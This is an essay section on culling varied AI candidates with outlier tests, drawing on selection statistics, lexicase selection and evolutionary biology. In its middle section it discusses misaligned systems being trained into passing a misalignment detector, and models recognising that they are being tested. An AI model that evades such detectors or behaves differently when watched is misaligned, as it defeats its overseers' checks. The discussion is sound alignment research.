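Test scores are partly luck. Suppose that all 20 candidates would get through exactly half of the forests a generator can produce, and the developer tests each candidate on 100 forests. The scores will scatter around 50, and the best will typically be about 59. On the next 100 forests, the winner will get through about 50. The best of many scores tends to overstate the quality of the candidate that earned it, and this selection error is larger when there are fewer tests. If each candidate runs on only ten forests, there is a two in three chance that at least one of these equally good candidates gets through eight or more.

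A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how large the error can be. For one candidate and n independent tests, the observed pass rate differs from the true one by more than t with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With N candidates, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than t is at most N times as large. Setting that total equal to δ and solving for t gives

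t = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score, including the winner's, is within t of its true pass rate. For 20 candidates and a δ of 0.05, t is 18 percentage points with 100 tests and 5.8 points with 1,000. With ten tests it is 58 points, which is too large to be useful. Adding candidates raises t only slightly, because N is inside a logarithm. Going from 20 candidates to 2,000 raises t on 100 tests from 18 points to 24.

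The guarantee covers only further tests drawn from the same source. If a language model wrote the 100 forests, the true pass rate in the formula is the pass rate on all the forests that model would write when asked in the same way. A candidate could score 95% on a million of them and still fail in the first real flood. Running more tests from one source reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it can't show whether the candidate would do as well on tests from a different source.

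### Rules for discarding

The developer also needs a rule that turns scores into decisions. Take four walkers, each scored from 0 to 10 on three outlier tests.

| Walker | Fallen tree | Flood | Ice | Average | Worst score | Chance under lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.7 | 3 | 1/2 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4.0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| D | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 4 | 1/6 |

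If the developer keeps the two walkers with the best averages, A and B survive. Ranking by worst score keeps B and D, which is sensible if any serious failure would be a disaster. But each walker's rank then depends on a single result, so the ranking is very sensitive to bad luck, and if no walker can pass one of the tests, they all tie. A more cautious rule discards only clear failures, such as walkers that score below 3 on any test. It removes C and keeps the other three. Because this rule doesn't select for the highest score, it is less prone to selection error. It is also the closest to natural selection as Lehman and colleagues describe it, where lineages only have to persist. But it may leave the developer with many survivors and no basis for choosing between them.

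All these rules discard C, the only walker who is any good on ice. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, gives such specialists a chance. It comes from genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that breeds computer programs, and its original job is to pick the parents of the next generation. La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, set out the procedure:

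1. Start with all the candidates and choose one test at random.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best score on that test.
3. Choose another test at random from those not yet used, and keep the best of the remaining candidates on it.
4. Stop when one candidate is left. If the tests run out first, choose randomly among those that remain.

The procedure then starts again with a new random order to pick the next parent. In the table, if ice comes first, C wins at once. If the flood comes first, A wins at once. If the fallen tree comes first, A and D tie, and the next test breaks the tie: A wins if it is the flood, and D wins if it is ice. Each test comes first a third of the time, which produces the probabilities in the last column. A developer could cull by running the procedure many times and keeping every walker it picks.

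Lexicase never selects B because B is not the best on any test, even though it has the second-best average and its worst score is better than any other candidate's worst score. La Cava and colleagues prove that, in general, lexicase can select a candidate only if it is best on at least one test and no other candidate beats it on some test while matching it on the rest. In Spector's example of five programs, the one with the worst average error has a 21% chance of selection under lexicase and a 4% chance under tournament selection, which here draws two programs at random and keeps the one with the better average. Another program, which ties for the best average, has no chance under lexicase.

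One remedy is epsilon-lexicase, which keeps every candidate within a margin of the best remaining score. With a margin of one point, B survives if the flood test comes first, because 7 is close enough to 8, and then beats A if the ice test comes next. This gives B a 1/6 chance of being selected and lowers D's chance by the same amount. La Cava and colleagues set the margin automatically, based on how much scores vary on each test. They developed epsilon-lexicase because fine-grained scores almost never tie, so ordinary lexicase ends up choosing by a single test. They also expect lexicase to work poorly when there are few tests. With only two, it can select at most two patterns of results, however many candidates there are. Developers with only a handful of laboriously written outlier tests will often face a similar limit.

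Whether to keep C depends on how the developer will use the set. If the agent can try several candidates in the new situation, C adds coverage with little downside. If the developer will deploy one survivor everywhere, C is a bad choice unless conditions are freezing everywhere. Practitioners seem to recognise this, since they often keep specialists during a search and go back to an overall score at the end. La Cava and colleagues, for example, returned the program with the lowest average squared error.

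Recent methods for improving language model prompts do much the same. *optimize_anything* (2026) keeps any candidate that is best at something, even if its average is poor. *GEPA* (2025) keeps prompts that lead on different training examples, because a search that always builds on the top performer often gets stuck. But GEPA finally returns the prompt with the best overall validation score, as *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out. That paper adds that this final choice assumes gains on the validation data are informative about unseen examples.

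### Do survivors of lexicase generalise better?

*Particularity* (Spector, Ding and Boldi, 2023) reports image-recognition results for a method that trains several copies of a network on different parts of the data, uses lexicase to choose one, and repeats the cycle from that copy. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection* (2023) explains that a network which gets a case right when all the others fail has probably learned some useful feature. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, six of seven network designs did better than with ordinary training, by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, and the seventh did 0.4 points worse. Choosing the copy at random also produced some of the improvement, and lexicase added only about 0.2 to 0.4 points over random choice on the same six designs.

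Results on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits some data, are mixed. In *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026), lexicase beat one rival selection method on 13 datasets and lost on 5, and beat a second, faster method on 10 and lost on 2. But Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, found that scoring each generation of programs on a different tenth of the training cases removes most of lexicase's advantage. Choosing by average error then did about as well on unseen cases as epsilon-lexicase, and was much faster. It also produced nearly as much variety, presumably because a small, changing sample lets different specialists score best in different generations.

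Research on prompts supports the same conclusion. In *SEPO*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used lexicase to choose which prompt to revise next. When they removed both lexicase and the stored collection of prompts, and just kept improving the best one, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 61.1% to 56.4%. From further comparisons, they attributed most of this benefit to keeping and revisiting several prompts, and a modest average gain to lexicase itself. This suggests that, for diversify-and-filter, having a varied set matters more than the exact rule for selecting from it.

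The study closest to actual culling is *Lexidate* (Hernandez, Saini and Moore, 2024). Hernandez and colleagues searched for machine learning pipelines, which are chains of data-processing steps that end in a model. They trained each pipeline on one part of the data and applied lexicase to its results on another part. The usual alternative, tenfold cross-validation, trains every pipeline ten times on different parts of the data and averages the scores. With the best of three ways of dividing the data, they detected no difference in final accuracy between the two methods on four of six tasks. They claim that their method shortens training and produces pipelines that are no more complex than those from cross-validation, and often simpler, but they do not claim better accuracy.

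Spector and colleagues also report an experiment that shows how much is lost when tests are redundant. A method called informed down-sampling tests each generation of programs on only a small sample of the training cases, chosen so that different programs pass different cases. On the Count Odds problem, 25 of 100 runs produced a program that passed unseen tests when the sample was a random 5% of the cases. One version of informed sampling, with samples of the same size, succeeded in all 100. On another problem, Small or Large, random sampling did better, succeeding 93 times against 69 for the informed version. The results still fit the arithmetic above, in which a second test helps a lot if it catches different candidates and not at all if it catches the same ones.

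In all these experiments, the unseen cases are of the same kind as those used for selection, such as more photographs from the same collection. The experiments therefore measure ordinary generalisation and do not show whether the results carry over to different kinds of cases.

### Culling and training on the same test

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) gives a good reason to discard failed candidates rather than use their failures to improve them. MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue something other than what their developers intend. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. The test is easy to get around, because any misaligned system that fails it is very close to another misaligned system that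 passes.

If the developer keeps the test for the end, discards every system that fails and tries another idea from the list, the first system to pass has a 50% probability of being aligned. This follows from Bayes' rule, since passing multiplies the odds of alignment, initially 1 to 9, by 9. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing to the training, MacDermott expects the probability to stay around 10%, because training makes small adjustments, and the smallest one that removes the penalty turns a misaligned system that fails into a misaligned system that passes. He acknowledges that the second figure, unlike the first, is an intuition about how training behaves rather than a mathematical result.

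He illustrates it with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first one who can, and this person turns out to speak French. Bob announces the sentence and the prize on a poster, and pays somebody who looked up the translation. The test is the same, but Bob's candidates had a chance to adjust to it.

In the example of the 20 candidates, culling on one test raises the chance that a remaining candidate is robust from 10% to 33%. If training on the test merely teaches all 20 to pass it, the test culls none of them and the chance stays at 10%.

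*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that training on a test can make the test less informative but can also produce more good systems. The odds that a system that passes is good are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often good systems pass than bad ones. Suppose training on strange forests ruins them as a test, so that every candidate passes, but raises the share of robust candidates from 10% to 40%. That is better than the 33% that culling without this training would give. If training instead raises the share only to 20% and lowers the likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 1.5, 27% of the candidates that pass are robust, and culling alone would have been better. Which policy is better depends on whether practice on strange forests teaches a walker to look for openings or only to remember those forests, and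 that has to be settled by experiment.

Commenters on MacDermott's post raised the possibility that the candidates share weaknesses, since alignment may be easy and many of the ideas work, or it may be hard and almost none do. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only when some ideas work and others don't. The longer reply adds that every failure should make the developer more pessimistic about the remaining candidates. In the earlier example, the method was equally likely to be worthless or to succeed a fifth of the time. If ten candidates turn out fragile, the eleventh's chance of success falls from 10% to 2%. The reply concludes that a good test is most useful for identifying bad training ideas so that the developer can replace them.

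Culling is also wasteful. With the numbers used here, 27% of candidates pass one test and 8% pass three, so a developer has to train about 12 candidates for each one that passes all three. This hardly matters for small simulated robots, but it matters a great deal for the largest models. According to the reply, probably no organisation would discard more than a few runs that cost billions of dollars each.

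MacDermott grants that culling gains little when aligned systems are rare and the tests are weak. If 1% of systems are aligned and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. He suggests that several decent, independent tests could together be as good as one excellent test, which is true but again requires independence. His test must also measure the same thing in every system, and it may not do so if some models recognise that they are being tested.

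### How quickly a test wears out

Culling becomes more like training when a developer reuses the same tests. MacDermott concedes that real developers look at which models scored well and try something similar next, rather than drawing ideas blindly from a list. Information about the test therefore leaks into the candidates even though nobody trains on it directly. Hernandez and colleagues likewise warn that judging many models on a fixed division of the data increases the risk of overfitting, where a model fits the peculiarities of the cases it is judged on.

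The formula for selection error gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a developer runs five rounds on the same 100 tests, with 20 candidates in each. If all 100 candidates were fixed in advance, the possible error is 20 points. If the developer instead builds each new round from variations on the previous winner, any of 20 candidates could have won each time, so about 3.4 million different candidates could have appeared. The formula has to allow for all of them, which raises the possible error to 31 points. This is a worst case, and reusing the tests can add much less error in practice.

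The experiments by Geiger and colleagues come close to extreme reuse. Their algorithm bred 500 programs for 2,000 generations, testing about a million programs on the same set of at most 168 training cases. On most of the artificial problems with noisy data, the gap between error on the training cases and error on unseen cases was larger for these programs than for programs chosen using a changing tenth of the training cases. On some of the smaller problems, changing the sample made no real difference. It also kept the programs shorter, and shorter programs tend to overfit less, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wear. The results still suggest a simple precaution of not using every test on every generation of candidates.

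Reusing large test sets seems to make them only slightly less reliable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to collect new test images for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell on both, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, which they attributed to slightly harder images. But models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by a larger margin, which is hard to explain if years of selection had rewarded luck. MacDermott also has the impression that overfitting through validation is much less of a problem than overfitting through training.

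This offers little reassurance about culling on outlier tests. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, enough that the formula allows an error of only 1.3 points even for a million candidates fixed in advance. A developer with a dozen hand-written disaster scenarios has no such protection, and repeated culling could quickly make the scenarios uninformative. It makes sense to use each one only once and to keep a few back for testing the final survivor.

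### Is an outlier test still anticipation?

People write the outlier tests, so each test is about an event, such as a flood, that its writer has already thought of. Culling would then be another way of preparing for what people can foresee, which is what Lehman and colleagues criticise in anticipate-and-train.

Alice's question to the passers-by suggests the best reply. Alice wrote the sentence, so she anticipated it completely, but the person who passed had not. That person could translate it only because of a general ability that would also work on sentences Alice had never thought of. A culling test has to be new to the candidates, but the developer can already know it. Anticipate-and-train requires the developer to foresee the situations that will matter, or at least enough of them that the policy generalises to the others, whereas culling requires only tests whose results predict something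 about unforeseen situations. For example, a fallen tree can reveal that a walker looks for openings, and the developer may then benefit during a landslide that nobody foresaw.

A developer can go further and take the tests from real events, which is closer to how Lehman and colleagues describe evolution. For example, a developer could freeze a set of driving policies in January and cull them in December on reconstructions of the year's strangest accidents, which nobody had to imagine. Simulated environments that generate their own tests are a faster version of this. The real-world version is slow and depends on people having accidents, but it does answer the objection for those particular tests.

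The author of a test still decides which abilities it can detect. A developer who never thinks of testing on ice will not notice that every survivor walks too fast for it. The developer also decides what counts as failing, which takes some idea of what will matter later. Tests from one person, or from one language model, are likely to miss the same flaws. If so, they are closer to repetitions of one test than to independent tests, and the chance that a survivor is robust may stay much closer to 33% than to 91%.

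The number of candidates that pass both of two tests is weak evidence of robustness. In the example, 27% of all candidates pass any given test. If the tests are independent in the sense used above, 43% of those that pass the first also pass the second, because robust candidates tend to pass both. But two tests that share a trick and reveal nothing about robustness could produce the same overlap. With 20 candidates, the developer can barely measure the overlap, since only about five pass the first test and the difference between 27% and 43% of five is less than one candidate. To tell a general ability from a shared trick, someone has to check many survivors on a third kind of problem that has as little as possible in common with the first two.

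## Evidence from living populations

Lehman and colleagues begin their case for evolution with the zebra mussel's invasion of the Great Lakes of North America. Ships carried the mussels from Europe in their ballast tanks in the late 1980s. The mussels spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes, even though their evolution had never directly exposed them to these lakes. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a self-driving policy trained only in the United States that could drive in Britain without further training.

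The Great Lakes were probably less strange to the zebra mussel than British roads would be to the car. Zebra mussels come from the region around the Black and Caspian Seas, and they had already spread along canals and rivers through much of Europe. The Great Lakes were also fresh water, in a similar climate. Intake pipes are a recent invention, but to a mussel they are hard surfaces with a current that brings food. A new habitat can be easier to live in than the old one if an animal's predators and parasites stay behind. The mussel clearly had traits that worked in unfamiliar lakes, but it's hard to tell how unfamiliar a place could be before those traits stopped working. A close relative, the quagga mussel, has since partly replaced it in much of the Great Lakes.

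### The species that failed

Invasive species are a biased sample for studying robustness, because a species is called invasive only if it succeeds somewhere new. Species that died in a ship's ballast tank, or a week after leaving it, are rarely cited as examples. Correcting this survivorship bias requires counting the failures too.

In 1996, the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter gave a rough estimate known as the tens rule. About one in ten imported species gets into the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. By "one in ten" they meant 5% to 20%, and they listed exceptions. On these figures, about one in a hundred species that reach the wild becomes a pest, as the zebra mussel did.

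Later counts have been higher for some groups. In 2005, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer examined the freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species established themselves and about half of those spread, so roughly a quarter did both. But people had introduced only about 5% of the native species, and they often picked hardy or useful animals and released them repeatedly, which improves the odds of establishment.

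These figures are evidence on coverage. If enough different species arrive in a new place, some will probably thrive there. The figures can't be used to test carry-over, because every species counted descends from lineages that had already survived billions of years of filtering, so there is no unfiltered group for comparison. Success rates between a tenth and a half are also not very encouraging for a developer who will deploy a single policy.

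### Mass extinctions as an outlier test

Fossils allow a better comparison, because the same groups of animals lived through both ordinary times and catastrophes. In 1986, the palaeontologist David Jablonski published a study of clams and snails that lived along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of North America late in the Cretaceous, the period that ended with the extinction of the dinosaurs. He asked whether the traits that had helped lineages survive before the mass extinction also helped them survive it.

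In ordinary times, species lasted longer if they lived along more of the coast or if their larvae fed and drifted in the plankton, and genera (groups of closely related species) lasted longer if they contained many species. None of these traits gave a genus a detectable advantage in the mass extinction. A genus was more likely to survive it if the genus as a whole had a wide geographic range, however narrow the ranges of its individual species.

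Biology's most direct evidence on carry-over is mostly unfavourable. After millions of years of filtering had favoured certain traits, an event of a different kind made them irrelevant. Having species on several coasts did help a genus, because at least one of them was more likely to escape the worst. No single animal can have that trait, which is an argument for deploying several different candidates at once.

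Jonathan Payne and Seth Finnegan later examined about 500 million years of seafloor invertebrates and found that widespread genera survived better in most intervals. The advantage was weaker in mass extinctions than in ordinary times. So the benefit of being widespread carries over to mass extinctions to some extent, but it is weakest when it would be most useful. An asteroid impact is also a very severe test, and a trait that doesn't help against one might still help with milder surprises.

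The fossil record also bears on the Lindy effect, which Lehman and colleagues think diversify-and-filter implicitly depends on. In 1973, Leigh Van Valen reported that within many groups, old lineages died out at about the same rate as young ones. Later researchers have disputed how well this holds, but if Van Valen was even roughly right, a long record of survival is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

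### Bet hedging

Some organisms spread their risks within a single lineage. Many desert plants, for example, produce seeds that don't all germinate in the same year, even when conditions look good. Biologists call this bet hedging, and Dan Cohen published the standard model of it in 1966.

Suppose a seed that germinates yields 4 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad year, while a dormant seed survives either way. If all the seeds germinate, the line multiplies by 4 in every good year and dies out in the first bad one. If half germinate, it multiplies by 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad year. When good and bad years alternate, the line grows by a factor of 1.25 every two years, or about 12% a year.

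Over one good and one bad year, the plant that germinates all its seeds has a mean multiplier of 2, compared with 1.5 for the plant that holds half back. A method that maximized the expected number of seeds next year would therefore select full germination, even though it leads to certain extinction. Growth over many years depends on the product of the yearly multipliers, and a single zero makes the product zero.

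The same model also shows why bet hedging is a poor example of robustness to the unforeseen. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates, the line multiplies by 1 + 3g in good years and 1 − g in bad ones. When a share p of years is good, long-run growth is highest at

g = (4p − 1) / 3.

If good and bad years alternate, the best fraction is a third, which gives growth of about 15% a year. If nine years in ten are good, the best fraction is 87%. A plant population adapted to that second climate would shrink by about 31% a year if good and bad years began to alternate, because it would multiply by 3.6 in each good year and by 0.13 in each bad one. Selection has fitted the fraction to the frequency of past droughts, which makes this an adaptation to what Knight called risk. The same is true of some examples that Lehman and colleagues give of evolution appearing to plan ahead. For instance, pines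 whose cones release their seeds only after a fire are adapted to an event that had happened many times before.

Bet hedging can still help with a new problem by accident, because variety that evolved for another reason may happen to cover it. Some microbes produce a few cells that behave differently from the rest whatever the conditions. *Beyond Resistance* (2026), a review of how bacteria respond to antibiotics and other stresses, describes these cells as pre-adapted subpopulations that can keep a lineage going. For example, a few dormant cells might survive a drug that no bacterium had encountered before if the drug kills only growing cells.

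### Hidden variation in molecules

Cryptic genetic variation consists of genetic differences that have no effect in the current environment but can have one after the environment changes. It is biology's nearest equivalent to underspecification, and researchers can produce it in a test tube.

Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, used an RNA molecule that cuts other strands of RNA. They copied it with errors, introducing about one mutation per molecule in each generation, and kept only the molecules that could still cut RNA. They ran two lines this way, adding to one a chemical that makes the molecule less stable. After ten generations, fewer than 1% of the molecules they sampled were free of mutations, yet both populations cut about as well as at the start.

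The researchers then replaced the phosphate at the target's cutting point with a version that contains sulphur, which the original enzyme cuts less efficiently. They took about 10^13 molecules from each varied line and the same number from the original, nearly uniform stock, and selected all three on the new target for eight generations. By the fifth generation, activity in the two varied lines had risen by an average of 19.5% and 15.5% per generation, about eight and six times the 2.5% rise in the uniform one.

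Sequencing helped to explain the difference. The most successful variant in the second line had four mutations that together more than doubled the reaction speed on the new target. When the researchers tested each mutation alone on the old target, three made no significant difference and one was somewhat harmful. A population could still carry them for several generations without losing its ability to cut.

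At the end of the first phase, Hayden and colleagues detected no molecule with all four mutations, but many in the second line already had two or three. In the first generation of the uniform line, none had three and only a fraction of a percent had two. The researchers sampled only a few thousand molecules out of trillions, so they could have missed a rare one with all four. Even so, the variety seems to have helped mainly by putting the population close to a good solution, which further mutation and selection on the new target then completed. A developer who only culls cannot improve a candidate that is nearly right.

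The experiment had only one uniform line for comparison and one new target, but later work supports its result. In 2019, Zheng, Payne and Wagner ran a similar experiment with a fluorescent protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026), the populations first accumulated mutations that left the protein's yellow fluorescence intact and then had to evolve green fluorescence. They adapted faster and reached higher fitness than populations without this hidden variation. They also took different genetic routes, while the other populations tended to converge on the same few changes.

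More genetic variety doesn't always speed up evolution. Li and colleagues also describe an experiment in which bacteria carried either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. The populations with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently evolve the new colour faster. A spare copy should be free to change while the other keeps doing the original job, but this advantage was often lost because mutations ruined one of the copies before it could become useful.

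It can also be hard to tell which variation is valuable. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) evolved each of four related enzymes towards the same new function. One that started out poor at it eventually reached a significantly higher level than the others. A cull based on the first round of results might well have removed it.

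### Evolutionary rescue

The researchers in these experiments kept the populations going whatever happened. In nature, a population facing a severe change may die out before it can adapt. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) defines evolutionary rescue as adaptation fast enough to save such a population from extinction. It describes the population's size over time as a U-shaped curve. Numbers fall as individuals that can't cope leave too few offspring, then recover as the descendants of those that can cope take over.

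In 2009, Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested this by exposing hundreds of yeast populations to salt concentrations that would normally kill them. Some recovered, some within 25 generations, but recovery depended on a clear threshold in population size. A population had to be large enough to contain resistant cells and to avoid dying out by chance after its numbers fell.

Larger populations are more likely to contain rare variants. If one cell in a million is resistant, a population of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one resistant cell, while a population of ten million almost certainly contains several. A set of 20 has a 0.002% chance. Yeast populations can be large enough to survive through extremely rare variants, but a developer with a few dozen policies needs robust solutions to be fairly common among the candidates.

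Bell and Gonzalez later scaled up the work. According to McGill University, where both worked, they used a robot running around the clock for several months to follow more than 2,000 populations of baker's yeast. The chance of rescue depended on how severe the change was, how quickly it came, and how much salt the populations had been exposed to before. Gradual change gives a population time to adapt in steps, so rescue is least likely when the change is sudden and extreme.

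Populations also lose variety over time. *The Dynamics of Adaptation to Stress from Standing Genetic Variation* (2022) reports an experiment that exposed genetically diverse yeast to several kinds of stress. The populations adapted using both existing variation and new mutations, but in most environments they quickly lost much of their initial diversity. *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue* (2023) cites a related result for a small fish, the least killifish. Populations that had passed through a bottleneck, a period when very few individuals were left to breed, responded to selection for heat tolerance 50% more slowly than normal ones. Culling AI solutions also creates a bottleneck, so a harsh cull may leave too little variety for a developer who intends to keep adapting the survivors.

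Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (2025) explains why cases in the wild are hard to confirm. Extinction depends partly on chance, so researchers need many populations to estimate its probability, and a population may recover because conditions improved rather than because it evolved. Researchers also often infer a rescue only afterwards, when a population has survived a stress that should have killed it. This introduces survivorship bias again, because populations that were not rescued are no longer there to study. *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue* (2023) adds that models and laboratory experiments often omit features of wild populations that affect how they grow and adapt.

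Rescue depends first on whether the population includes members that can resist the salt. Adaptation then happens by exposing every member to the salt and losing those that can't resist it, which is very different from picking a policy after a few trials.

### Survivors of one stress under another

Rescue experiments usually test a population on more of the same stress. Lachapelle, Colegrave and Bell (2017), in *The effect of selection history on extinction risk during severe environmental change*, tested carry-over to a different stress, using a single-celled green alga with an unusually well-documented history. One group had lived in the light, in comfortable conditions, for about 20 years. From three of its lines, Bell had started 2,880 new lines and kept them in the dark with a chemical food source, and only 241 (8.4%) survived. Forty of the survivors then gave rise to 96 lines grown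 in steadily saltier water, and ten of these were still alive at a salt concentration similar to seawater.

This gave the researchers three sets of algae, which had survived zero, one or two severe stresses. They took 20 spores from each set and grew three cultures from each spore in each of six environments, for a total of 1,080 cultures. Three of the environments were those in which the algae had evolved, and three were new: a herbicide, copper sulphate and acid. The researchers set the strength of the new stresses by testing them on six wild-type strains, not on the algae they were comparing. Each week they transferred a twentieth of every culture to fresh liquid, and counted a culture as extinct if they found no living cells in it two weeks in a row.

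The algae that had survived earlier stresses were more likely to go extinct under the new stresses than the algae from the comfortable environment. Differences in initial population size did not explain this. Extinction rates were also highly repeatable among algae with the same history, so surviving harsh conditions in the past predicted a higher risk of extinction.

Lachapelle and colleagues had given reasons to expect either result. A mutation that protects against one stress sometimes protects against others, but it can also be harmful under other conditions, and mutations that are harmless in the dark may be harmful in the light. The dark-adapted algae had an extra disadvantage because every new test took place in the light without their usual food. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this effect, assuming it simply added to the effect of the new stress.

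The experiment combined culling with further evolution. After the first losses, the surviving lines kept evolving in the dark or in salt for many generations, so they adapted to the test as well as passing it. The AI equivalent would be culling the candidates and then training the survivors on the test. Culling alone might have harmed performance in other conditions less. To find out, researchers would have to expose varied algae briefly to one stress, then move the survivors to another before they could specialise.

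In experiments with wild yeast, populations that had adapted to long-term starvation went extinct more often than others when they first met a new, unrelated stress. But those that survived the first exposure were more likely to avoid extinction through further evolution. The first finding is the relevant one for a policy that has to handle a new situation on its first attempt and can't learn from it.

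Adaptation to one stress can carry over to another when both require similar defences. Plants that tolerate one heavy metal sometimes tolerate another, and the mechanisms that protect against salt and heavy metals may overlap. But Coates (2025) notes in *Plastic responses to past environments shape adaptation to novel selection pressures* that there is little direct evidence that responses evolved for past conditions also prepare plants for new ones. A developer can expect shared defences only when the unforeseen problem resembles the test in a relevant way.

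Experiments on molecules have had mixed results. Li and colleagues describe one in which researchers selected a yellow fluorescent protein strongly for its original function. The resulting variants folded more reliably, tolerated more mutations, and then evolved a new colour more quickly. But Hayden, Weikert and Wagner (2012), in *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme*, found that a population of RNA enzymes became less robust while adapting to a new task, mainly because a single fragile variant took over. Selection for performance can produce robustness as a by-product if robustness helps with the task, but it will also reduce robustness when that improves the score.

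### Where the analogy breaks down

By common estimates, more than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct. Lehman and colleagues are surely right that life as a whole is extremely robust, and they think it would probably survive even a full-scale nuclear war. But life as a whole can survive even if almost every species dies, so its robustness is little reassurance to anyone relying on a particular species.

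Selection also favors whatever persists, whether or not it is useful. The zebra mussel is a success by that measure, even though it blocks people's water pipes. Hayden and colleagues found a more extreme case in the first of their varied lines of RNA enzymes, where one variant grew to 31% of the population in eight generations. When they made that variant separately, it couldn't cut the new target. It worked only when other, active enzymes were present, probably by forming a complex with them. A developer who kept whatever spread best through a population could end up deploying something that doesn't work by itself.

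Some of the robustness in the analogy also comes from what animals do during their lives. Lehman and colleagues contrast a self-driving car with a person driving in Britain for the first time, who copes by paying attention and learning, and can slow down when confused. Evolution produced that ability to learn, but culling can't reproduce it if the policies all use the same fixed learning method or no longer learn after deployment.

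Not all such behaviour requires learning. Lehman and colleagues mention toads, which try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, and mice, which fear open spaces. Mammals generally respond to possible predators quickly and with many false alarms, because running from a shadow does much less harm than ignoring a predator. These rules would work against a predator the species had never met. A developer would hope to find simple, cautious policies like these among the survivors of a cull. But an animal that follows them loses some food and time every ordinary day, so training that rewards only ordinary performance might eliminate such policies before the cull begins.

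Robustness can undermine itself, which Frank calls the paradox of robustness in *Robustness and complexity* (2023). If a species evolves an extra defence against cancer, losing one of its older defences matters less. Selection then does less to maintain the older defences, and harmful mutations in them can spread. Eventually the species may depend on the new defence to make up for the decay of the old ones, so losing it would leave the species worse off than before the new defence evolved.

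Frank thinks the logic is compelling but admits that good examples in biology are hard to find, partly because nobody can watch the steps happen. His best example is from computing, where engineers once paid for very reliable hard drives because a failure destroyed data. When they began to spread partly duplicated data over many drives, a single failure mattered little, so they switched to cheaper drives that fail more often. He also discusses Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold correctly. It makes some otherwise harmful mutations nearly harmless, so they accumulate. Some of these mutations may be useful if the environment changes, as in the experiments on cryptic variation, but many would do damage if Hsp90 stopped working.

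The same thing could happen in a cull that scores only overall success. A walker with poor eyesight but an excellent map might pass every test in the forest, because the map always shows where the openings are. The results would give the developer no reason to prefer a walker who can also see well. To detect the weakness, the developer would have to take the map away during a test, which requires knowing that the walker depends on it.

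## Evidence from simulated evolution

In a simulation, researchers can run evolution twice with the same mutation rates and number of generations, and change only what the organisms have to survive. Biologists can rarely isolate the effect of selection this way in a living population. The simulated organisms are extremely simple, so these experiments are better evidence of what selection can do than of what it usually does in nature.

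### Changing goals with shared parts

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved small logic circuits in a simulation. Some populations evolved toward one fixed goal, and others toward a goal that kept changing but always combined the same sub-goals. The fixed goal produced tangled circuits, while the changing goals produced modular ones, in which a separate group of components handled each sub-goal. Kashtan and Alon suggested that the changes had led the population to a region of possible designs where good solutions to all the goals lie close together.

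Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested how such circuits cope with later goals. Their circuits had four inputs, x, y, w and z, each either true or false, and one output. One goal was to compute (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Every 20 generations the goal switched to a similar one, such as (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z), where EQ is true if its inputs match. This switch reverses the right answer for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal is right for only half the inputs on the other.

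After a few thousand generations, populations that had evolved under switching goals often adapted to the next switch within a single generation, usually with one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal took about twelve times as many generations to adapt to a new one and needed about five times as many mutations. Parter and colleagues traced the difference to a few positions in the genome where a small mutation can convert a whole module, for example from XOR to EQ. They got similar results with simulated RNA molecules that had to fold into changing shapes.

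This shows that a population can store its past goals in its genome, but robustness to unforeseen situations requires success at goals it has never faced. The populations adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar sub-goals and to goals with one unfamiliar sub-goal. But populations that had evolved under switching goals adapted to randomly chosen goals as slowly as the fixed-goal populations, or more slowly. This suggests that success carries over to a new problem only if the problem has the same structure as the old ones, and a developer can't check that for a situation nobody has foreseen.

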